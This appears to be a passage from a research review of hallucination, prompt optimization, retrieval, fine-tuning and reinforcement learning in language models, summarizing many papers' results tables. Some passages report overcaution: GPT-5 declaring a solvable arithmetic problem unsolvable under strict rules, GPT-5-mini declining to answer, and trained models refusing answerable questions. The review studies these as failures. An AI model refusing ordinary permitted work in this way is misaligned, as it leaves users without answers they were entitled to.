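*Guided Decoding and Its Critical Role in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Uğur, Yılmaz and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on hallucination. The system it tests answers questions about Turkish legal documents and must list, in a fixed format, the identifiers of the documents it used. The researchers compared three programs that enforce this format, with zero, one or two worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of hallucinated references, meaning references to documents that are not among the correct ones.

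| Model | Examples in prompt | Outlines | XGrammar | LM Format Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 1 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 2 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0 | 3.20 | 3.08 | 3.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 1 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 2 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

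Uğur and colleagues conclude that guided decoding and worked examples complement each other. But they never ran the system without guided decoding, so the table can't show whether guided decoding reduced hallucination. In the same table, examples in the prompt mattered more than the choice of program. For Llama, one example cut false references from about 3% to between 0.2% and 0.5%.

No program was consistently best. With two examples, the percentages correspond to between one and eight false references out of 1,622, too few to rank the programs. The measure also does not capture whether the cited document supports the answer. A stricter grammar that allowed only the identifiers of the retrieved documents would make invented references impossible, but the model could still choose the wrong document.

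## Do better prompts and retrieved documents still help once the weights are trained?

Prompts and retrieved documents mostly still help after training. They can supply facts that the weights don't contain, so they should be harder to replace with training than decoding methods are. But training can also make a model rely less on the text in its prompt.

### How a program searches for a better prompt

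In automatic prompt optimization, a program improves the prompt by trial and error, using a set of example questions and a scoring rule. Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, use a loop in which the weights of the model that answers the questions never change:

1. The program picks one of the prompts found so far and tries it on a small batch of training questions.
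2. A second language model reads the failed attempts and rewrites the prompt.
3. The program tries the new prompt on the same batch and keeps it only if the total score rises.
4. It scores every prompt it keeps on a separate validation set. The one with the highest score becomes the final prompt.

When the validation score stops improving, Forge also writes new training questions aimed at recurring mistakes. Across eight benchmarks, this raised the average score by 16.5 points compared with the original prompts.

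Some of such a gain may not be an improvement in accuracy. In one of Forge's runs on HotpotQA, the system had to name the actor who played Marty McFly. It correctly answered "Michael J. Fox", but the reference answer was "Michael Andrew Fox". Forge recorded this as a failure and wrote new questions about which form of a name to give. A prompt that fixes this error raises the score but adds nothing to the model's knowledge, since the first answer was already true.

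Adding the questions that Forge wrote to the data for reinforcement learning with GRPO raised scores by 4 to 8 points in all three comparisons at matched budgets. So failures found during prompt search can improve reinforcement learning, but these comparisons didn't test an optimized prompt on a trained model.

### Alternating prompt search with fine-tuning

Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024) tested this in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*. Their method, BetterTogether, alternates between optimizing the prompt and fine-tuning the weights, using the model's own successful attempts for both. To improve the prompt, it runs the system on training questions, records the attempts that end in a right answer, and tries random selections of these records as worked examples. To improve the weights, it takes records like these, replaces the optimized prompt in each with the plain version, and fine-tunes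 the model on them, so that the model learns to produce the same answers without the worked examples.

HotpotQA is the most relevant of the three tasks because the system has to find two Wikipedia abstracts among five million and answer from them. The model writes two search queries, one after the other, and then the answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that match the reference, averaged over three runs on 1,500 questions.

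| Model | Neither | Prompts | Weights | Prompts, then weights | Weights, then prompts | Prompts, weights, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 17.2 | 33.8 | 22.9 | 36.3 | 33.0 | 37.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 13.2 | 33.3 | 12.2 | 32.7 | 34.2 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.6 | 46.9 | 34.8 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 46.7 |

The three-step sequence beat prompt optimization alone by 3.8 points for Mistral and 1.5 for Llama-2, and did about as well for Llama-3. Optimizing the prompt twice brought no improvement for any of the three models, so extra searching doesn't explain the gains. Fine-tuning by itself did little, even though it could draw on all 1,000 training questions while each prompt search used 350. This is probably because the plain prompt produced few right answers to learn from.

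The other two tasks were school mathematics and classifying iris flowers from their measurements. In seven of the nine combinations of task and model, a method that optimized both prompts and weights scored highest. Both exceptions involved Llama-3, the strongest of the three models. However, the count of seven uses the best of the three sequences in each case. The full three-step sequence beat every prompt-only and weight-only method in just four of the nine.

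### Prompt search before reinforcement learning

In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) replaced the fine-tuning step with a version of GRPO that can train a system made up of several model calls. They first optimized the prompts with MIPROv2, which searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples, then trained the weights with those prompts fixed.

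The first task, Banking77, is to sort customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories. In PAPILLON, the model removes private details from a request before it consults an outside model, and a judge model scores both the final response and the amount of private information leaked. In HoVer, the system searches Wikipedia in four rounds for evidence about a claim. All scores are averages over three runs.

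| Task and model | Neither | Prompts | RL | Both | Gain over best part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.4 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 63.7 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Banking77, Qwen3-8B | 64.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 69.1 | +3.2 | +2.9 |
| PAPILLON, Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.5 | +2.6 | −5.1 |
| PAPILLON, Qwen3-8B | 78.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 81.1 | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| HoVer, Llama-3.1-8B | 59.5 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 68.3 | +4.9 | +4.2 |
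| HoVer, Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 | +0.5 | −8.2 |
| Average | 66.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 | +2.2 | −1.5 |

Ziems and colleagues report that combining prompt optimization with reinforcement learning improves accuracy by 11% over the original system, 5% over prompt optimization alone and 3% over reinforcement learning alone. These are relative gains, and the average gains in percentage points are 7.1, 3.4 and 2.2. The combination ties with reinforcement learning in one case and does worse in another.

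Only the two HoVer rows test the use of evidence, and they show opposite patterns. Reinforcement learning alone raised Llama's score by only 0.7 points, but it added 4.9 once the prompts had been optimized. Ziems and colleagues suggest that a weak system produces too few good attempts for reinforcement learning to reinforce, and that better prompts produce more of them. Qwen didn't need better prompts to benefit from reinforcement learning, which alone raised its score by 10.4 points. Prompt optimization alone raised it by 8.7, and adding reinforcement learning to the optimized prompts gained only 2.2 more. If the published margins are standard deviations across the three runs, the fall in Qwen's gain from reinforcement learning after prompt optimization is far too large to be chance, but the rise in Llama's could be.

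HoVer's score measures whether the roughly 100 passages the system returns include the relevant ones, not whether the system then judges the claim correctly. Some individual cases do bear on grounding, though. One claim states that Manning Field was named after the American football player Eli Manning. The original and prompt-optimized systems both wrote this in their notes as fact, although no passage they had retrieved supported it. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote that the search results did not mention it, so the next step could look for it. Ziems and colleagues chose such cases from those where reinforcement learning did best, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

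Reinforcement learning took 18.7 hours on two processors, while prompt optimization took 1.4 hours on one, about a 27th of the processor time. This difference makes the comparison unfair to prompt optimization, which came within about a point of reinforcement learning on average. The difference matters less when the two methods are combined, because prompt optimization adds little computation, so a developer with enough compute for reinforcement learning might as well optimize the prompts first.

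But a better training recipe could raise scores more than the combination does. In a later experiment on HoVer, Ziems and colleagues grouped attempts differently and tuned the settings further. Qwen reached 75.3 with reinforcement learning alone, compared with 71.5 for the combination in the table. They did not try optimized prompts with this recipe.

### Can detailed instructions hold back a stronger model?

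Llama-3 gained nothing on HotpotQA from adding fine-tuning to prompt optimization. Prompts themselves may also lose their value as models improve, an effect Khan (2025) calls the prompting inversion in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*. Khan gave three OpenAI models school mathematics problems with no instructions, with a request to think step by step, or with strict rules. Under the strict rules, the model had to act as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and use no outside common sense.

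| Model | Questions | No instructions | Step by step | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

The errors show how a rule can backfire. In one problem, a girl sells 15 cups of lemonade at $2 each on Monday and 20 cups "at the same price" on Tuesday. Under the strict rules, GPT-5 answered that the problem could not be solved because "the same price" might mean the same total. An instruction to use only the retrieved passages could plausibly cause similar refusals, where a model fails to draw an obvious inference because no passage states it.

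The evidence for an inversion is thin, however. The rules led by four questions out of 100 on GPT-4o, which could be chance. The GPT-5 result is firmer, with 79 errors under the rules against 48 with the step-by-step prompt, but the rules did no worse than no instructions. Khan asked each question only once. The GPT-5 version label is also dated October 2024, long before that model's release, so it is unclear which model produced the GPT-5 results.

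A planning task produced nearly the reverse pattern. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), chain-of-thought and a more elaborate prompt improved GPT-5-Thinking but made GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro worse. With both prompts, GPT-5-mini much more often declined to give a solution or asked for clarification. So stronger models don't always need plainer prompts. Automatic prompt optimization doesn't depend on a general rule about which models need plainer prompts, because it tests each candidate prompt on the model that will use it and can discard instructions that do harm. Forge's 16.5-point average gain came with a 2026 model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which suggests that good prompts still matter for fairly recent models.

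### Guidance that disappears after training

A prompt can also help during training and then be removed. Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) used hints for mathematics problems this way in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong. Their method, Guide-GRPO, addresses this weakness, which better prompts seem to have fixed for Llama on HoVer.

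For each problem, the model first makes several attempts without help. If all of them fail, it tries again with a hint in the prompt. GPT-4o wrote the hints from human solutions, with instructions to suggest an approach without revealing the steps. Training then has to make the successful attempts more likely when the hint is absent. It therefore weights each token by the ratio

P_new(token | problem) / P_old(token | problem, hint)

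Each token's ratio is its probability under the model in training, without the hint, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt, with the hint. A token that was likely only because of the hint has a low ratio, so it counts for less.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B without hints, averaged over seven sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Right answers |
|---|---|
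| None | 38.4% |
| SFT on the human solutions | 40.4% |
| GRPO | 49.3% |
| GRPO, hints when every attempt fails | 51.0% |
| GRPO, hints when under 25% of attempts succeed | 50.5% |
| GRPO, hints always | 41.0% |

Occasional hints add 1.7 points to ordinary GRPO, while constant hints remove most of GRPO's benefit. Nath and colleagues argue that a model given constant hints never learns to reason robustly without them. In other tests, the gain from occasional hints ranged from 0.3 points for the same model with room for longer answers to 3.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

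Nath and colleagues also derived how much the hints should help in a single small training step. If the model solves a problem with probability p without a hint and makes k attempts, the extra improvement is proportional to

p × (1 − p)ᵏ × (average advantage of the attempts with hints)

With eight attempts, the product of the first two factors is 0.043 when p is 0.1, 0.002 when p is 0.5, and zero when p is zero. By this estimate, hints help most with problems the model rarely solves, and not at all with problems it has no chance of solving alone. Hints are therefore unlikely to help with facts missing from the weights, although the experiments cover only mathematics.

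Users of the trained model don't have to supply hints. Hints raised the untrained model's success rate, but Nath and colleagues don't report testing the trained model with them, so it is unclear whether hints would still improve its answers.

*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) goes further and moves written instructions or domain knowledge into the weights. It splits the text into parts, generates practice questions, and has the model answer each one with only the relevant parts in its prompt. It then trains the model to give such answers without that text. The method needs as few as three example questions and did better than earlier methods of this kind. It suits instructions that stay the same for every user. Documents that change daily are better left in the prompt, because they would require constant retraining.

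### Retrieval after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning and retrieval can both give a model new facts, and researchers at first mostly treated them as rivals. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) summarizes the early results. One study found retrieval more effective than further training on raw text, while Balaguer and colleagues, who fine-tuned on generated questions and answers, found that fine-tuning and retrieval worked well together. Part of such a gain may have little to do with knowledge. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on questions and answers also teaches the model the format of the test, so a higher score could come from learning either the facts or the format.

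*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct under all four conditions: no documents, documents in the prompt, documents stored in the weights, and both. Of the four benchmarks, PopQA has questions about single facts, while the other three include questions that need several steps.

| Benchmark | Neither | In prompt | In weights | Both | Gain over best part | Interaction |
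|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 10.7 | 48.7 | 23.3 | 48.7 | 0.0 | −12.7 |
| HotpotQA | 16.0 | 30.3 | 21.0 | 31.0 | +0.7 | −4.3 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 21.0 | 21.0 | 23.7 | 22.0 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 30.3 | 31.3 | 29.7 | 36.7 | +5.3 | +6.0 |

On PopQA, training the model on the documents more than doubles its score when the prompt contains no retrieved text, but adds nothing when that text is included. If training had removed the same share of errors with retrieved text as it did without, the two methods together would have scored about 56%. Both methods supply the same facts, and the model uses them more reliably when they are in the prompt than when it has to recall them.

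ComplexWebQuestions is the exception, since neither method helps much alone but together they add 6.3 points. Judging from the scores, each benchmark seems to have had 300 questions, so the standard error of a single score would be two to three points. PopQA's negative interaction is therefore more trustworthy than the positive one on ComplexWebQuestions. Results from a model with only one billion parameters also may not generalize.

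Retrieval can add more after training that teaches a skill than after training that stores the documents. TruthRL, which taught models to abstain, is an example. A developer can also train the retriever. In *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) found that training the retriever and the answering model separately, together or in two phases made little difference to the answers. The strategies required considerably different amounts of computation, so the one that requires the least is usually the sensible choice.

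### Why a tuned model may ignore its documents

Retrieval can help only if the model uses what it retrieves. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that instruction tuning encourages this only at first, even though many of its examples ask the model to work with a supplied text.

One study tested models on passages that contradict what the models learned in pretraining, such as one implying that the capital of France is Lyon, and counted how often the answer followed the passage. As Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on TULU, a general instruction dataset, this share rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. The same rise and fall appeared with two other models and two other datasets. Prompting the model to prioritize the passage over its own knowledge didn't prevent the fall.

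The decline is easy to miss because it often began while the model's scores on standard benchmarks were still rising, well before the model had gone through the training data once. One of those benchmarks, SQuAD, tests reading comprehension, but its passages agree with the facts, so a model can still answer correctly from memory.

Goyal and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. The decline remained when they removed training examples that mentioned the countries or capitals in the test, so the model had not just memorized conflicting facts. It also remained when they kept only examples that included a supplied text.

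The result depended on whether the model needed that text. If a passage states that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question is which instrument she played, the model needs the passage to answer. If the passage is about Einstein instead, the model can answer from memory. Early in training, examples like Emmy's produce the largest errors, and correcting them teaches the model to use the passage. As those errors shrink, examples like Einstein's have more influence. The model can reduce its remaining error on these by relying on memory, so training pushes it back towards doing that.

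Goyal and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified network with one layer. There, the score of a possible answer y is a weighted sum:

score(y) = a_p × (support from the passage) + a_s × (support from the subject) + a_r × (support from the relation)

The weights a are the attention the network gives to each part of the input. The subject here is "France" and the relation is "capital". Suppose the passage gives "Lyon" a support of 4, the word "France" gives "Paris" a support of 4, and everything else is zero. With attention of 0.7 on the passage and 0.3 on the subject, the scores are 2.8 and 1.2, so the softmax gives "Lyon" 83% of the probability that the two answers share. If the attention shifts to 0.4 and 0.6, "Lyon" gets only 31%. The proof shows the first training step moves attention towards the passage and the second moves it back. In Llama-2-7B, average attention to the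 passage also rose and then fell, though Goyal and colleagues don't claim that this caused the change in its answers.

Like NQ-Swap, these tests give a model credit for repeating a false passage. But a model that answers from memory instead will also ignore a correct passage when its memory is out of date, and outdated memory is one of the main reasons to use retrieval.

### Repairs and their costs

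The most direct fix is to remove training examples that the model can answer without the supplied text. When Goyal and colleagues removed the quarter of examples that were easiest to predict without it, the model's reliance on the text barely declined. However, the model did worse on standard benchmarks, and such examples are hard to find in the many datasets that don't separate the question from the supplied text.

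Another option is to add training examples in which the passage contradicts the model's memory, so that answering from memory is always wrong. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) includes ConFiQA, a dataset of such examples, in its training data for this reason. In Goyal and colleagues' test, adding 10% of such examples to the Alpaca data helped with altered biographies, which resembled the new examples, but made no difference on a different kind of conflict, in which the model must end a famous saying with the wrong word. Accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%, presumably because the model had learned to avoid answers that agree with the facts.

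Goyal and colleagues also tried training only the weights that control attention, to keep the model from memorizing new facts. This helped on one of three conflict tests and can lower scores on standard benchmarks.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, traced a similar loss to the chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Tuned models became worse at using information in the user's message when the template was present. They hypothesize that models learn to give less weight to the user's text because few instruction examples depend on it. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, they describe adding a special marker to the examples that do depend on it. This improved performance on tasks that depend on the supplied text.

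Training heavily on such tasks can make a model worse at following instructions. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on them made its answers more faithful to the source but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%. The answers also became shorter, but the score fell even among answers of similar length.

### Training with the passages in view

In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared models tuned on the same 29,000 examples, either with or without the relevant passages. The table shows their average scores on 11 question-answering benchmarks that supply a text, and their scores on one of these, NQ-Conflict, whose passages contradict the model's memory.

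| Base model | Average, tuned without passages | Average, tuned with passages | NQ-Conflict, without | NQ-Conflict, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

Lee and colleagues found that training with passages made every model better at using them, especially when a passage conflicted with the model's memory. Goyal and colleagues saw reliance on the passage fall during training, even when every training example came with a text. Both findings can be true, because Lee and colleagues compared finished models and did not follow them through training. A model tuned with passages could be past its peak reliance on them and still rely on them more than a model tuned without them.

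In the main experiments, the model learned to predict only the answer. When Llama-3.1-8B also had to predict the words of the passage during training, its average score with passages in the prompt fell from 61.2 to 50.3, below the 57.7 of the model tuned without passages. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model then stores the passage in its weights instead of learning to look it up.

When the test questions came without passages, the models tuned without passages did better instead. For the same reason, training with passages can protect existing knowledge. Among models trained on deliberately false answers, those that saw a supporting passage memorized fewer of those answers and retained more of what they had known before. Training with passages could reduce the damage that Gekhman and colleagues found when models learn unfamiliar facts.

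The model tuned with passages also scored 5.3 points higher than the one tuned without them when both used AdaCAD, a decoding method related to context-aware decoding. Its lead shrank as the number of retrieved documents grew, possibly because a model that relies heavily on its documents is more easily misled by irrelevant ones.

Many systems have to answer questions both with and without documents. Lee and colleagues found that an even mixture of the two kinds of training example gave the most balanced single model. Choosing between two separate models did slightly better, with an average of 56.7 against 55.6. The choice depended only on whether the prompt contained a passage, not on whether the passage was correct, so if retrieval returns a false passage, the system uses the model that is more likely to repeat it.

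## Does it matter whether fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that a model already gives at least occasionally. Hints, better prompts and a short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand (a "cold start") can all make good answers more frequent. A cold start should help most when a good answer takes a form the model rarely produces by chance, such as long written reasoning, a valid search command or "I don't know".

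The practice spread with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. Its developers found that RL alone was slow and led to poorly structured answers that mixed languages (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*). A cold start fixed these problems and improved performance.

Not every system needs a cold start, which is fine-tuning before reinforcement learning (RL). About half of the papers covered by *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of systems that search for information over many steps, skip it. The others report more stable and faster training. Without a cold start, the model in *InfoAgent* (2025) hardly learned from RL. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), the model reached about the same final accuracy after RL with or without a cold start,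 but without one it occasionally collapsed into producing garbled search commands.

### Twelve reasoning models and their starting points

These results concern task success. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the training recipe also affects factual recall. They compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, with no documents to consult. The "SFT only" models learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model, a method called distillation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

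| Recipe | Counterpart → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| SFT, then RL | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
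| RL only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| SFT only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| SFT only | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| SFT only | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| SFT only | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
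| SFT only | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models with both stages improved on both benchmarks. The other eight each got worse on average, although four of them improved slightly on one benchmark.

The first group is weaker evidence for this pattern than it looks. Qwen3-32B is the same trained model with its reasoning turned on or off, so that pair can't show what training did. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4-9B are finished chat models, which were used as counterparts because the base models were unavailable or too expensive to run. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B is compared with a base model, and its gain on SimpleQA is about 26 questions out of 4,326.

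Accuracy also falls when a model never finishes its answer, which isn't hallucination in the usual sense. Yao and colleagues used a judge model to check wrong answers for two faults. One was repeating the same flawed reasoning, sometimes until the model ran out of space, and the other was giving a final answer that didn't match the reasoning. The judge found repetition in 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong TriviaQA answers and a mismatch in 4.3%, compared with 5.8% and 1.0% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. Even if DeepMath-Zero would otherwise have got all of those questions right, the two faults would explain only about 12 of the 20 points it lost.

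### The same pair of models with the opposite result

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) found that hallucination rose after RL or training on long reasoning, even in DeepSeek-R1, which had both stages. Li and Ng tested models on TruthfulQA, HalluQA (a similar benchmark in Chinese) and HaluEval, where the model picks the factual answer from two candidates. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers or, for HaluEval, correct choices. The last three rows are for FSPO, their own training method.

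| Before → after | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base → FSPO | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → FSPO | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 |
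| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → FSPO | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 beats DeepSeek-V3 in one study and loses to it in the other. The training is the same in both studies, so the difference must come from the tests. Long reasoning may help a model recall an obscure fact but also give it more chances to arrive at a popular misconception. The HaluEval scores need caution, though. Guessing would get 50%, so a score of 11.6% suggests that the model tended strongly to pick the false candidate or that the scoring program couldn't parse many of its answers.

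Li and Ng blame rewards that depend only on the final answer. If a model gives the right answer with probability p and earns 1 for it and 0 otherwise, the training signal averages p times some vector, but its standard deviation is √((1 − p) / p) times that average. The ratio is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01, so learning from questions the model rarely gets right is very noisy. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal. This is a good argument for a cold start, which raises p, but it explains less well why RL would add errors, since a missing signal leaves the model unchanged. Li and Ng argue that the model has to keep its output varied to find rewarded answers, and that this variety produces more hallucinations.

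FSPO (factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization) also rewards the reasoning. A checking model compares each sentence with Wikipedia passages and scores it +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average score to the reward for the final answer, then adjusts GRPO's advantage sentence by sentence. If an answer has an advantage of +0.8 but contains a contradicted sentence, the tokens in that sentence get −0.8. If an answer has a negative advantage, the tokens in a supported sentence get a positive advantage.

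FSPO raised all three models' scores on every benchmark, and the best results came from the base model, which had no SFT. So RL without SFT first doesn't have to make a model less factual. In Li and Ng's training curves, FSPO also did better than GRPO trained on the same data with only the final-answer reward, which suggests that the choice of reward matters.

### What a fair comparison needs

In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a review of 312 papers and developers' own reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) object more generally to comparisons like Yao and colleagues', because labels such as "RL only" describe whole recipes that differ in data, rewards and optimization methods as well as in stages. DeepSeek-R1 is also far larger than MiMo-7B-RL-Zero. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed released models rather than training their own.

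Yu and colleagues looked for evidence that a specific intervention improves reasoning while making a model less factual. They required a comparison that changed only that intervention and showed both a gain in reasoning and a loss in factual reliability, each larger than its own margin chosen in advance. None of the 58 sources they checked met this standard, though the trade-off may still exist.

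A proposed experiment would test whether rewards favour guessing by starting every run from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) and assigning the reward rules at random. Researchers would run each rule several times, keeping the data, compute budget, optimization and evaluation fixed. They would then measure hallucinations, useful answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same questions.

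That design varies the reward, but it would work equally well for training stages, with four conditions: neither stage, SFT alone, RL alone, and SFT followed by RL. Testing the order would require a fifth condition, RL followed by SFT, which none of the experiments below includes. They show only whether doing SFT before RL is better than skipping SFT.

### Four conditions from one checkpoint

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) come closest to this design in *Abstain-R1*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to say "I don't know" and explain what is missing when a question can't be answered from the information given, such as one that asks for x² + y without defining y. SFT used 4,600 worked examples, and RL used a larger set of mathematics problems, of which about 30% were unanswerable. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

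| Measure | Neither | SFT | RL | SFT, then RL | Gain over best part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 48.8 | 55.4 | 53.3 | 57.2 | +1.8 | −2.7 |
| Answerable: no false refusal | 81.2 | 82.7 | 87.5 | 79.6 | −7.9 | −9.4 |
| Unanswerable: refused | 9.4 | 51.9 | 65.1 | 68.1 | +3.0 | −39.5 |
| Unanswerable: refused and explained correctly | 0.6 | 37.0 | 8.5 | 55.1 | +18.1 | +10.2 |

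RL alone taught the model to refuse but not to explain why. The untrained model almost never gave a correct explanation, so RL had very little to reinforce. SFT raised the share of correct explanations to 37%, and RL then raised it to 55%. This is the strongest evidence here that starting with SFT can make RL more effective. Starting with SFT improved refusal by only three points over RL alone, and the combination refused more answerable questions than either stage alone. The SFT examples and most of the test questions came from the same collection, which probably favours the models that had SFT.

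Extra training doesn't fully explain the benefit. Liang and colleagues ran a longer SFT that included the RL questions and lasted as many training steps as RL. That model refused more unanswerable questions (78.4%) and explained more of them correctly (63.6%), but got only 47.1% of the answerable ones right. The reward mattered at least as much as starting with SFT. Without a penalty for refusing answerable questions, SFT followed by RL got 46.1% of them right instead of 57.2%, a larger drop than leaving out SFT caused. With five examples in its prompt, the untrained model refused 59.2% of unanswerable questions and explained 44.4%, both higher than with SFT alone.

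A cold start can also do lasting harm. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) tested the same four conditions on questions about videos, with SFT on another model's written reasoning:

| Benchmark | Neither | SFT | RL | SFT, then RL | Gain over best part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 66.0 | 60.1 | 66.1 | 61.7 | −4.4 | +1.5 |
| MVBench | 67.1 | 64.0 | 71.2 | 64.3 | −6.9 | −3.8 |
| VideoMMMU | 54.7 | 53.8 | 56.4 | 53.5 | −2.9 | −2.0 |

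Here the two stages interfere on every benchmark. SFT on low-quality examples made the model worse, and RL repaired little of the damage. Hu and colleagues describe a similar limit in other research, where RL can partly restore abilities that SFT has weakened, but not fully once the model has overfitted its examples.

### Teaching abstention before rewarding it

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested two cold starts meant to teach abstention before GRPO. One replaced a random 30% of the example answers with "I don't know". The other followed R-Tuning and replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong. The reward was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable value for abstaining, shown in brackets below. One of their measures was

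Abstention recall = abstentions / (abstentions + wrong answers)

These are the results for Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, a small IBM model. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Abstention recall | Right, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical: none | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 12% | 48% |
| Medical: RL only (−0.25) | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 13% | 50% |
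| Medical: random SFT, RL (−0.25) | 39.0% | 40.0% | 21.0% | 34% | 49% |
| Medical: R-Tuning, RL (−0.25) | 47.0% | 45.0% | 8.0% | 15% | 51% |
| Mathematics: none | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.03% | 0% | 46% |
| Mathematics: RL only (−0.25) | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Mathematics: random SFT, RL (−0.5) | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% | 60% | 57% |
| Mathematics: R-Tuning, RL (−0.5) | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% | 57% | 39% |

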